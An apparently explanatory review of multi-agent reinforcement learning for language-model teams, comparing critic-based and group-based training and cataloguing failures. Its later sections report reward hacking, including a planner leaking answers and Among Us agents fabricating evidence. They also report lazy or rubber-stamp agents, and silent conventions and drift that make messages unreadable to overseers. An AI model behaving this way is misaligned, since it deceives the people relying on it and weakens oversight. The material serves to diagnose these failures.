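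A critic with modest ranking ability can still be useful. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a PPO critic in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At every step, a 4B model proposed four actions. The researchers tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, and the critic estimated the value of the resulting situation. Choosing the action with the highest value succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals.

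Yet the same critic put only 57% of action pairs in the right order. It got 71% right in the quarter of pairs where its two values were furthest apart. It also ranked 11 of the 12 pairs correctly when one action always succeeded and the other never did. The overall figure probably understates its accuracy, because the correct order was estimated from only three continuations per action. Mistakes between nearly equal actions also do little harm. The critic in C3's test might show a similar pattern, since the correlation of 0.29 includes both nearly equal and clearly different actions.

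Training on the ALFWorld critic's preferences improved the policy. Gao and colleagues used a second model to predict what each action would lead to, had the critic value the predicted outcomes, and updated the policy towards the preferred actions without any task reward. The policy's success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. When majority-vote preferences replaced the critic's, the same procedure left it at 56.9%.

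### Training the same team in three ways

Chen and colleagues also used the Reasoner and Actor to compare training methods. They started from Qwen3-4B and used eight rollouts per problem. In the main setting, they limited each message to 512 tokens and trained five teams per method. In a second setting, they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and trained one team per method.

| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | MATH500, 2,048-token limit | Average gain on four benchmarks, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
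|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 88.5 | – | – |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | +1.17 | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 at step 250, 1.9 at the end | About +1.0 at step 250 | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | +2.26 | 120 million |

With the shorter limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points on MATH500 (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.1), a reliable difference between training runs. C3 also led on MATH500 when a third agent checked the answer. On two easier benchmarks, CMATH and GSM8K, it led by less than half a point, but the starting model already scored close to the maximum on both.

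The short limit probably accounts for much of the MATH500 gap. The untrained team scored 88.5% with 2,048 tokens per message, higher than any trained team scored with 512. So in the main setting, the teams may mostly have been learning to finish within the limit. With the longer limit, C3 was only 0.6 points ahead of MAPPO on MATH500. Its clearest gain was on AMC23, where it scored 81.1% against MAPPO's 78.3%.

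In the longer setting, the team trained with MAGRPO broke down late in training. It drifted far from the starting model, and its responses ran to the token limit. Chen and colleagues therefore also report its scores at step 250, before the breakdown, which were about the same as MAPPO's. Each method was trained only once, so we can't know how often MAGRPO would fail like this, or whether C3's lead of about one point over MAPPO would appear again in further runs.

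The results favour C3 over both alternatives, but they are weaker evidence about critics in general. MAPPO did worse than MAGRPO with the short limit and about as well with the longer one, but its critic was another copy of the small mmBERT encoder, and work on single models suggests that some of its other settings were also poor choices.

### What trainers have learned from single models

Doubts about critics for language models go back at least to VinePPO in 2024. Gao and colleagues cite it as one of several works in which critics ranked possible next steps with close to chance accuracy. Instead of using a critic, VinePPO estimates values by completing a partial solution several times, an idea C3 extends to teams. In 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO tried to fix the critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) builds on both.

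One repair concerns how much an update relies on the critic. Single-model methods usually treat tokens as actions and add up the TD errors with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the current forecast, so the critic serves only as a baseline. If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage is a single TD error and depends almost entirely on the critic. Even at 0.99, the advantage relies heavily on the critic, because a reward 1,000 tokens later has a weight of only 0.00004. VAPO adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response. Qi and colleagues set it to $1-1/(0.4L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens, so the final reward keeps a weight of about 8% at the first token, however long the response is.

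VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change, and uses actual final rewards as the critic's targets instead of the critic's own later forecasts. Qi and colleagues add two changes. They restrict forecasts to the range of possible rewards, since an ordinary output layer can predict a success rate above 1 or below 0. They also stop rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, because rescaling turns small leftover errors into large updates once a model solves most of its problems.

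With these changes, a critic can match or outperform group averages. Qi and colleagues gave each method the same number of responses, sampling one per problem for the critic and 16 per problem for the group-based method. Their critic did better with a 1.5B model and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about as well with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a critic without the two new changes stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps. These comparisons don't count the critic's extra computation and memory.

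Giving a critic information that the policy won't have can help too. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sudoku puzzles, with the model filling one cell per turn. An ordinary critic did worse than a group average over four runs, but a critic that also saw the solved grid did better than both. The ordinary critic had to work out much of the solution before it could tell whether a partly filled grid was correct so far.

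Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a mixture of the group's average and the critic's forecast that gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. On Sudoku, the mixture beat the critic alone, but not the group's average. The critic ended up with more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, even though training with the critic alone had gone worst there. They suspect that bad early forecasts had misdirected the policy, which then recovered slowly. Their critics had only 20 steps of training before the policy began to learn.

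Wen and colleagues rely most heavily on the critic. For maths proofs, their method writes up to 10,000 new tokens from a point in an earlier attempt, then has the critic score the result instead of finishing the proof. It does this only on problems where the critic's recent forecasts have been accurate. The method exceeded GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later reached 20.6%. Learning stalled when they removed the per-problem accuracy check from a variant of the method. Chunks of 2,000 tokens did worse than chunks of 10,000, perhaps because a longer passage gives the critic more to judge. Training on critics' forecasts can therefore work, as long as the trainer can tell when they are reliable.

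GenAC provides the most direct evidence that a critic that ranks steps more accurately also trains a better model. In Shan and colleagues' comparison on six maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 50.2%, VC-PPO with its conventional critic 50.4%, and GenAC, whose critic ranked steps more accurately, 51.9%. The gain over VC-PPO was only 1.5 points, and each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary PPO.

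### Why the team studies disagree

Liu and colleagues found that a centralised critic beat MAGRPO, by a wide margin on one four-turn Minecraft task. But in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, MAGRPO beat MAPPO. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Way of working | In parallel, with private histories | In sequence, with the Actor reading the plan |
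| Length of task | One to four turns | One plan and one solution |
| Reward | After every turn | Only for the final answer |
| Critic | Language model with billions of parameters | Encoder with about 300 million parameters |
| MAGRPO's samples | Two per history in the four-turn tasks | Eight complete runs |

The number of turns explains some of the difference. A good critic is more useful in long tasks because it can remove the noise that extra turns add to the total reward, but it is also harder to train there. The Sudoku task also had many turns, and an ordinary critic did worse on it than a group average.

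Intermediate rewards probably helped Liu and colleagues' critic, because each TD error contained a real reward as well as two forecasts. MAPPO also fell further behind MHGPO when the final score was the only reward. However, Qi and colleagues trained successful critics with only final rewards, so a good critic can do without intermediate ones, though their absence may expose a weak critic.

It is less clear whether working in parallel matters. A critic that sees every agent's history can account for private drafts, which a group's average misses. In Chen and colleagues' team, the Actor already reads the plan, so their experiment, which compares a critic with no critic, can't show much about the benefit of centralising one. Neither study tested the same team working both in parallel and in sequence.

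Response length may have affected MAPPO more than the other methods. Its trainer divided each message's advantage by the number of tokens in the message, but C3's did not. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 512 tokens gets −1/512 per token, half the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 256 tokens. The longer answer may have failed because it ran out of space, so this puts MAPPO at a disadvantage when the main task is to learn to finish within 512 tokens.

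The critic's training is another likely cause. Chen and colleagues warmed up MAPPO's critic for 64 steps but also rescaled advantages across each batch, which Qi and colleagues found harmful on a small set of problems and mildly harmful on a larger one. The critic's small size is a less convincing explanation, because Shan and colleagues gained little by enlarging conventional critics. The form of the input may matter more. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, a method that maintains beliefs about the context outperformed plain actor-critic baselines, especially in multi-turn tasks with richer context.

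Each group of researchers reported results that favoured its own method. Chen and colleagues list one set of learning rates and penalties for all three methods' agents. Settings that suit C3 may not suit the others, which could be why MAGRPO broke down. Liu and colleagues gave MAGRPO only two samples per history in Minecraft, so in the last turn each response could be compared with only one other. On a pass-or-fail task with a 50% success rate, a baseline from one other run has a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.19 for a baseline averaged over seven.

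The most plausible explanation is that the method with the better baseline performed better in each study. The Minecraft study compared a large critic that received regular rewards against very small groups. The maths study compared a small critic with a questionable training recipe against groups of eight that all started from the same problem. Neither result shows that one approach is better in general.

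### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would use one team and separately vary the features that existing studies changed together. The two coders would suit this because they can work in parallel or let the main agent read the helper's code first. Researchers could give them one or four attempts at each problem and reward them after every attempt or only at the end. With one attempt, the two reward schedules are the same, so these choices make six versions of the task.

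In each version, the researchers would train teams with four signals:

- the average of a group of complete runs, without branching;
- a critic's forecast from before each message, used only as a baseline;
- the same critic's forecast from after each message, used as credit;
- C3's reruns.

The critic should be trained with the best available recipe, which includes training it before the policy starts to change, keeping its forecasts within the range of possible rewards, and not rescaling advantages. Both a conventional critic and one that reasons would be worth testing. Each method should get the same tuning effort and the same total computation, including the computation used to train the critic. The token limit should be high enough that few answers reach it. With five training runs per combination, testing even one type of critic would require 120 runs. Leaving out the comparison between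 parallel and sequential work would halve that.

The researchers should also measure how well the critic ranks messages throughout training, since a critic that ranks an untrained team's messages well may become less accurate as the team changes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends checking critics against continuations of this kind, and repeating identical reruns to measure how much the results vary by chance. Two independent sets of 16 continuations per message, run at regular intervals, would provide both the reference and an estimate of its noise.

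If the critic helps equally as a baseline and as credit, its benefit doesn't come from ranking messages. If using it as credit is better only where its rankings are accurate, then ranking matters, and trainers should check the rankings before relying on them. If groups of complete runs perform as well as the critic over four attempts, the critic's large lead in Minecraft probably came from the small groups that MAGRPO had to use.

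## How jointly trained teams go wrong

The falling score made MAGRPO's breakdown in Chen and colleagues' experiment easy to see. Other failures can go unnoticed because the team's score holds steady, or even improves, while one agent stops contributing, a checker stops checking or the messages turn into a private code. Researchers knew some of these problems from classical multi-agent learning. Others come from the way language-model training averages over tokens and turns.

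### The reasoner that stopped reasoning

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits maths problems between a planner and a reasoner. The planner decides what to do next, the reasoner does the calculations, and they alternate until the planner writes a tag to end the exchange. In the multi-turn version, one model plays both roles, and the reward for both depends on whether the final answer is correct.

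In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a team, and the reasoner became a lazy agent. In one transcript, the team has to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner notices the repeated L but misses the repeated E, and calculates 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner replies with a blank. The planner declares the problem finished, and the reasoner copies out 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260, which the reasoner could have found by counting the letters.

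To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to one message and check how much its predictions for the next message change. If they barely change, the message had little influence. Before training, the agents influenced each other substantially. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

The team's accuracy hardly showed this. On MATH500, a 7B model scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% afterwards, a difference of three problems. New prompts, which told the planner to leave the calculations to the reasoner and the reasoner never to give trivial replies, raised the score to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence. The training reward showed the problem more clearly but only later, falling to zero after about 150 steps with the 7B model. A 3B model collapsed after only 20 steps.

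Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of ReMA's objective, which divides each run's update by its number of turns, $T$. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise contribute, its actual contribution is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Suppose two runs continue from the same point and both succeed with an advantage of +1, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the two-turn run and 1/4 in the four-turn run, so training reinforces the messages in the two-turn run twice as strongly. During the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others.

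This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues state that the short run also gets a smaller penalty when both runs fail, but under their formula it gets a larger one. With an advantage of −1, the short run's weight is −1/2 and the long run's is −1/4. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the short run's larger rewards and larger penalties cancel on average. The division favours short runs only where most continuations score above the group's average, for instance after a good opening plan.

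### Paying agents for their influence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns and adds two rewards, one of which is for influence. To measure influence, the trainer hides a message, checks how the probability of the next message changes, and averages the result over similar messages from other runs so that the exact wording matters less. Taken literally, the published formula would reward messages with less influence because of the order in which it subtracts, so its sign is worth checking before use.

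The other reward is for restarting well. The reasoner can write a marker to discard its earlier replies and begin again. It earns the reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, the 7B team scored 52.0% with ReMA and 58.4% with Dr. MAMR. The reasoner's influence now rose during training, and the reward no longer collapsed. Removing one part of the method at a time gave these scores:

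| Version of the 7B team | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Dr. MAMR, still dividing by turns | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Dr. MAMR, no influence reward | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Dr. MAMR, no restarts | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

The influence reward made the largest difference on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the division by turns was not the only cause of laziness. Some of Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA may come from extra training, since its model was first trained on examples of restarting that GPT-4o helped to write.

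Preparation might also explain why Wan and colleagues had better results with ReMA. They fine-tuned their model on 800 sample conversations before reinforcement learning, a step that Zhang and colleagues skipped. In one setting, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70% over 500 steps. In other settings, with different turn limits or reply lengths, the team ended up repeating itself at length or writing empty replies after a few turns.

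Influence is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. The planner's mistake about ELLIPSE strongly influenced the reasoner, which copied it. Dr. MAMR limits the danger of rewarding such mistakes by giving influence a small weight relative to the outcome. CCPO and SHARP avoid it by removing an agent's work and measuring the change in the score.

Lazy agents are a familiar problem in classical multi-agent learning, but mostly among agents that act at the same time. Zhang and colleagues had expected turn-taking to discourage laziness, because a blank reply leaves the next agent with less to build on. Neither ReMA nor Dr. MAMR has a critic, so their results don't show whether a centralised one would help. In principle, a centralised critic could help if the trainer compared its forecasts before and after each message, because a blank reply would leave the forecast unchanged and earn no credit.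 CoLLM-CC's critic wouldn't help this way, because both agents share one TD error per turn.

### Evaluators that check only whether an answer is finished

An agent can also stay active but reduce its role to a simple rule. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 36 teams of small Qwen3 models on maths and code, using group comparisons instead of a critic. In one design, an evaluator either accepts a generator's answer or sends it back for revision. In another, three voters answer separately and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them.

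Every team improved, but the evaluators learned only part of the job of evaluating answers. In one maths team, the evaluator accepted only 73 of the 756 wrong first answers that had been cut off at the length limit, but it rejected only two of the 99 wrong first answers that were complete. It had learned to check whether an answer was finished, which helped because the generator could finish a cut-off answer on the next turn. For the 1.7B and 4B models, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator.

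The aggregators learned to follow the majority. Two of the trained aggregators scored within half a point of a simple majority vote. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, these aggregators chose the lone voter's answer in only 4 of 21 and 3 of 25 cases, respectively. Such cases made up less than 2% of the 1,412 test problems, so the team reward did little to train the aggregators to use the voters' arguments. Such an aggregator ignores most of what its teammates write, although its accuracy looks normal.

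A similar narrowing happened in one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, where the planner had to break a problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on with an empty plan. With two 1B models, the planner soon chose the empty plan almost every time. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for badly formatted plans, which an empty plan avoids. With two 8B models, the planner kept using more elaborate plans for harder problems.

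Agents' behaviour can narrow during training without harm. In the MHGPO search team from *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, the rewriter settled on two short queries, the reranker on two or three documents and the answerer on brief replies. The researchers think each role found an efficient routine, but they can't rule out entropy collapse, in which a model loses the ability to produce varied responses. A rising score is consistent with both explanations, but testing the agents on questions that call for a different routine would help to distinguish between them.

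A centralised critic would probably make little difference here, because the evaluator's and aggregator's rules both raised the team's expected reward, and an accurate critic would assign them higher values.

### Short messages with a loud voice

Sharing one set of weights creates another problem, which Zeng and colleagues found in their training logs. Their trainer averages the gradient over the tokens of each response, so a short response counts as much as a long one. Averaging over more tokens also cancels out more of the differences between their gradients. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the average shrinks with the square root of the response's length. An aggregator that writes 250 tokens would then have an average gradient √16 = 4 times as large as that of a voter that writes 4,000.

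In the maths teams, the role that decided the final answer received a far larger share of the gradient for the shared weights than of the calls, and the agents that solved the problems learned slowly. The voting team of 1.7B models peaked at 46.5% with shared weights and 50.9% with separate ones. When Zeng and colleagues scaled each role's update by its average response length, the shared model learned almost as quickly as the separate ones and reached about the same peak.

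Giving the voters and the aggregator separate weights also caused problems. The three voters shared one set of weights, which the trainer updated three times per training step, while it updated the aggregator's once. After the voting team peaked, the voters' responses became more random and hit the length limit more often, and accuracy fell. A logged measure related to this randomness rose during the decline, so developers can use it to detect the problem. Combining the three updates into one did not slow learning, and the decline no longer appeared before the test ended.

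A single model that Zeng and colleagues trained alone in the same way also declined, so this decline was not really a failure of teamwork. They were already using the per-agent normalisation from Dr. MAS, and it did not prevent the decline. Each team was trained only once, but the experiments that changed the weighting or the number of updates give good evidence about the causes. A critic would change the advantages without changing either of these, so it is unlikely to solve the problem.

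Researchers in classical multi-agent reinforcement learning have long known that sharing weights can make it harder for agents to learn distinct roles. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where cooperation collapsed when all agents shared one policy. Sharing weights only within smaller groups delayed the collapse. The imbalance between short and long responses is new with language-model agents, because classical agents usually choose a single action at a time.

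### Gaming the shared score

Agents can also raise their score without doing what the designers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. Wan and colleagues saw this when they rewarded the planner for consistency. They sampled several answers from the reasoner and gave the planner the share that matched the most common answer. If seven of ten answers agreed, the planner earned 0.7, whether or not they were right. The planner could get all ten to agree, and earn 1.0, by stating an answer itself.

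Planners trained this way often gave the answer away. They lost points for putting it in the standard answer box, but still included it elsewhere. The reasoner adapted by checking the planner's work. A stock phrase about going through the solution to ensure it was correct appeared 30 times as often as under Wan and colleagues' usual reward, which is based on how often the reasoner's answers are correct. The planner solved the problem and the reasoner reviewed it, the reverse of what Wan and colleagues had intended. Plans were less detailed under the usual reward.

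Agents have also learned to invent evidence. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to complete tasks and identify an imposter who is killing them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect.

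After each message, the trainer asks every living crewmate how likely it is to vote for each player. The speaker's reward is the change in the crewmates' total probability of voting for the true imposter. If that total rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the speaker receives 0.6, even if its evidence is false. The trained crewmates often made up whatever evidence was most convincing. They also won about twice as many games as crewmates trained on the game's ordinary rewards, so the fabrication could not be detected from the win rate.

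The imposters learned to imitate this style of accusation, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Sarkar and colleagues think the false claims could be dangerous outside the game, but they leave training for truthfulness to future work. A reward could depend on whether each claim matches the game's records, though claims would be much harder to check in an open debate.

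In a third case, the cause of failure is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct laziness by adding scores from a model that rates individual reasoning steps. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But their published formula adds the score to the probability ratio instead of the advantage. If they trained the team that way, the score did not act as a reward and only changed which updates were clipped, which could itself have destabilised training.

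Other rewards in this field have obvious weaknesses, but the failures they might cause are so far only possibilities. Agents in Liu and colleagues' writing tasks could learn to write fluent but false summaries. MAPoRL's debaters could learn to fool the trained verifier, and the bonus for influencing the majority could favour persuasion over accuracy.

Reward hacking is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Language gives agents more ways to hack rewards, since a message can satisfy a scoring rule or convince a teammate without being true. A centralised critic doesn't protect against this, because it learns to predict the same flawed score. A more accurate critic could help agents exploit that score sooner.

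### Silence as a signal

Sarkar and colleagues trained their crewmates with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. When this penalty was too weak, every team trained with reinforcement learning began to write random tokens within a few rounds of training and stopped improving. MAGRPO and the multi-turn version of ReMA have no such penalty, but their messages won't necessarily become unreadable.

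In some runs, all the crewmates learned to write blank lines when it was their turn to speak, so only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted for the speaker. They also learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness a murder or vote out anyone who left. The crewmates won nearly every game against the first imposter with these conventions, but an imposter that knew about them could stay quiet too.

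The crewmates could tell from the blank lines who belonged to the group, even though the lines resemble the work of lazy agents. A developer could notice the problem by seeing the win rate rise while discussion disappears.

The remedy was to stop training one of the four crewmates. It kept speaking normally, so voting out anyone who spoke would no longer work. A second problem was that words for game actions, such as moving or reporting a body, began to appear in conversation. Training the models to predict what they would observe next helped them keep using ordinary language. In describing these failures, Sarkar and colleagues don't give win rates with and without each fix, so it is unclear how much keeping the messages readable affected performance.

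Each agent in this experiment learned with independent PPO and had its own local critic, whose only input was what that agent had seen and heard. A joint critic would probably not have prevented the silence. It would have learned that silent teams usually win, and Lyu and colleagues proved that joint and local critics give the same average policy update once both have converged.

### Messages that only some readers can follow

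In classical experiments, agents with no language invented private codes because communication helped them win. Language models start with a language that people understand, so the concern is that training will lead them away from it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that a joint reward favours messages containing only the distinctions a partner needs, and that nothing in such a reward keeps those messages readable to people.

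The most careful measurements come from single models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models to solve school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions. They trained each combination of model and method five times. Other language models then read the beginning of each solution, without the question, and tried to guess the final answer, which should be easier when the solution is easy to follow.

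The Llama and Gemma models wrote solutions that were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. The Qwen model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that this drift towards harder-to-follow solutions occurs when a model has to learn something new, though three models and one set of problems are limited evidence.

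The five separately trained copies of Llama also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning, and so did the copies of Gemma. Each copy had apparently drifted in its own direction. If teams behave the same way, replacing one agent with a copy from another training run could break the team's communication, and such a copy might also be a poor monitor. Random drift should be more limited in a team's messages than in private reasoning, because another agent has to understand the messages. But that agent is learning too, so outsiders may still be unable to follow them.

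Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift caps the reward a model can earn. Their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that becomes more accurate than people has drifted even if its explanations are perfectly clear. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable messages must make a team less capable.

There is less evidence of deliberate concealment. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models told to invent a covert language produced messages that an outside model understood less well, but this resulted from prompting, not a joint reward. The silent crewmates are the closest case under joint training. Neither experiment shows a trained team hiding information in ordinary-looking text.

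Some designers remove the text altogether. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, have agents exchange the numbers from a model's last hidden layer, which can carry more detail than words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that third parties can then no longer read the exchange. This loss of oversight comes from the design, so it occurs even if training introduces no drift.

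### Does joint training make a team more predictable?

In joint training, each agent learns a settled role and adapts to its teammates, so the agents become more predictable to one another. This predictability can depend on keeping the team exactly as it was in training, as the role swap in *Stronger-MAS* showed, so it does not necessarily make the team easier to oversee.

An agent's title may also be a poor guide to what it does. A supervisor might trust an answer because an evaluator approved it, but Zeng and colleagues' evaluator approved 97 of 99 complete but wrong answers. In the ReMA team that learned from the consistency reward, the planner was solving problems and the reasoner was checking the solutions. Developers can find such changes by giving an evaluator answers with known mistakes, or by removing messages to see whether any agent uses them.

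None of the experiments on drift or private conventions used a centralised critic, so there is no direct evidence that one makes a team's messages easier or harder to understand. A critic that receives every message still uses them only to predict reward. Developers who want readable or truthful messages have to encourage them through the reward, the penalties or the choice of teammates.

The need for oversight grows with the size of the team. Zhang's survey cites a report by the Chinese company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, far more than a person could follow message by message. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developers of the earlier Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that directs the others and kept the sub-agents fixed, to avoid unclear credit and unstable training. Keeping the sub-agents fixed may also make private codes less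 likely, because the directing agent has to write instructions that an unchanged model can understand. A fixed crewmate helped in Among Us for the same reason.

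## Does a jointly trained team beat one trained model?

Freezing the sub-agents avoids some of the problems of joint training. Using a single agent avoids every problem that comes from having teammates, because it has no partner to misread, leave the work to or share credit with. In principle, its best policy is also at least as good as the team's, because a model that read everything the agents read could write all their responses itself. In the Climb Game, for example, a single controller found the payoff of 11 that teams with either kind of critic missed.

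This argument assumes that one model can read and write that much. But its context is limited, and it writes one token at a time, while several agents could work at once. A fair test would train the team and the single model on the same tasks, with the same feedback and the same number of parameters, turns and tokens. The comparisons so far match only some of these.

### One larger model against two smaller ones

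In their actor-critic study, Liu and colleagues chose single models about as large as the team's two agents combined, with 4 billion parameters for writing and 7 billion for coding and Minecraft. They trained each single model with GRPO and with an actor-critic method. The actor-critic version did better on all five tasks, so it is the one in this table:

| Task | Single model | Team, CoLLM-CC | Turns, single and team | Tokens written, single and team |
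|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 94.7 | 95.2 | 1 and 1 | 374 and 362 |
| Paper introductions | 95.3 | 95.0 | 1 and 1 | 392 and 376 |
| CoopHumanEval | 62.5 | 75.2 | 1 and 2 | 91 and up to 664 |
| StrBuild | 49.8 | 68.5 | 1 and 4 | 413 and up to 1,912 |
| HouseBuild | 55.9 | 52.7 | 1 and 4 | 904 and up to 3,536 |

The team's token counts are the average per agent and turn, multiplied by the number of agents and turns.

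The writing tasks give the cleanest comparison, since the team and the single model each had one turn and wrote about the same amount. Their scores were within half a point of each other. The team was faster, taking 1.8 seconds per summary against 4.0, because its agents are smaller and write at the same time.

The team's 12.7-point lead on coding is hard to attribute to teamwork. The team got a second attempt after an error report, while the single model got only one attempt. Liu and colleagues limited single models to one turn because feedback for a single model would differ significantly from feedback for a team. The team also had a newer main coder, a Qwen3 model one generation ahead of the single Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

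Much of the gap seems to have existed before joint training. With ten attempts per problem, the trained single model solved 63.3% of the problems at least once, while the untrained pipeline of the team's two models solved 85.3%. In one version of the earlier MAGRPO experiments, both sides had one turn, and two 3B models scored 4.5 points above a trained 7B model on CoopHumanEval, whose problems are easy to divide, but 4 points below it on the ordinary HumanEval.

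In Minecraft, extra turns didn't guarantee a better result. The single model built a more accurate house in one turn than the team did in four, although the 3.2-point difference comes from only two test houses. In StrBuild, the CoLLM-CC team was almost 19 points ahead, but the MAGRPO team, with the same four turns and hints, scored only 50.6, about level with the single model. The single model was much better at keeping blocks of the same material apart, with only 0.4% of neighbouring blocks matching, against 7.3% for the team. Liu and colleagues point out that it didn't have to predict which materials a partner would use.

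### When a second agent helps

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* compares a trained single model with teams on six tasks that divide information or abilities between two agents. The table compares the single model with the plain team, whose centralised critic takes the raw joint history as input. The standard errors are calculated from the spread across five training runs.

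| Task | Single model | Plain team | Team's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Building | 30.1 | 80.6 | +50.5 | 5.6 |
| Multi-Source Gathering | 19.7 | 47.6 | +27.9 | 2.1 |
| Resource Gathering | 70.1 | 78.4 | +8.3 | 4.7 |
| Stateful Tool | 55.8 | 59.2 | +3.4 | 4.3 |
| Cross-Lingual Gathering | 51.9 | 45.1 | −6.8 | 2.3 |
| Filesystem Wrangling | 66.9 | 58.9 | −8.0 | 5.1 |

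Only three of these differences are more than twice their standard error. The team was clearly better at Bridge Building and Multi-Source Gathering, and the single model was clearly better at Cross-Lingual Gathering.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how much of the work can happen in parallel. In Bridge Building, two agents can inspect pillars and build from both ends at once. In Filesystem Wrangling, the editor can't act on a file until the explorer has found it and passed on its location in an earlier turn. The agents therefore work in sequence, and a single model that can both read and edit doesn't need the handover.

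This explanation fits the extreme results better than the middle ones. Stateful Tool also requires one agent to look up a fact and pass it on before the other can act, yet the team did slightly better there. Both differences are small enough to be noise, so the two tasks may not differ.

The team also had more resources. Every agent is a 4B model, so the team had twice the parameters of the single model. In Bridge Building, each response can inspect up to three pillars, so two agents can make 24 inspections over four turns. If the single agent worked under the same limit, it could make 12. Some of the 50-point lead may therefore come from being able to do more per turn, which is an advantage of a team but doesn't require skilled cooperation. The paper reports equal rollout budgets for the two kinds of team, but not for the single model.

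BCMAAC, the team with belief contexts, beat the single model on all six tasks, including Filesystem Wrangling (73.0 against 66.9). The researchers interpret this as a sign that good collaboration can make up for the drawbacks of handovers. But the single model lacked the structured records and extra labels, which might have helped it too.

### A comparison with equal budgets

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) matches the budgets more carefully. It compares a trained team with the same number of agents that were trained alone and work alone, and counts a success for the lone agents if any of them solves the task. This best-of-N baseline is hard to beat. If each agent succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of four independent agents succeeds in 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of tasks, so a team of four has to score above 76% to show any gain from talking.

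In their exploration task, agents look for the exit from a maze. Every junction has three doors leading deeper, and the exit is one of 27 rooms at the far ends. A full search can take 780 moves, usually more than an agent can make within its 8,192-token limit. Each agent explores its own copy of the maze, has no set role, and decides when to send or read messages.

All agents in a team are copies of one Qwen3-1.7B model. The trainer runs eight teams of four agents on each problem and compares their rewards without using a critic. A team that fails gets 0. A team that succeeds gets 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of its token allowance it used, so a team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875. The solo agents trained on the same problems, with the same number of agent runs per update and the same token limit per agent.

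The four-agent team did better than best-of-four, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The six-agent team led by about seven points, which was significant. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six working alone. Communicating and independent agents both approached a perfect score in the largest groups, so the benefit of communication was reaching that level with fewer agents.

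The teams had learned to divide the search. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits tend to try the same door first. Teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door, while communicating teams did about equally well wherever it was.

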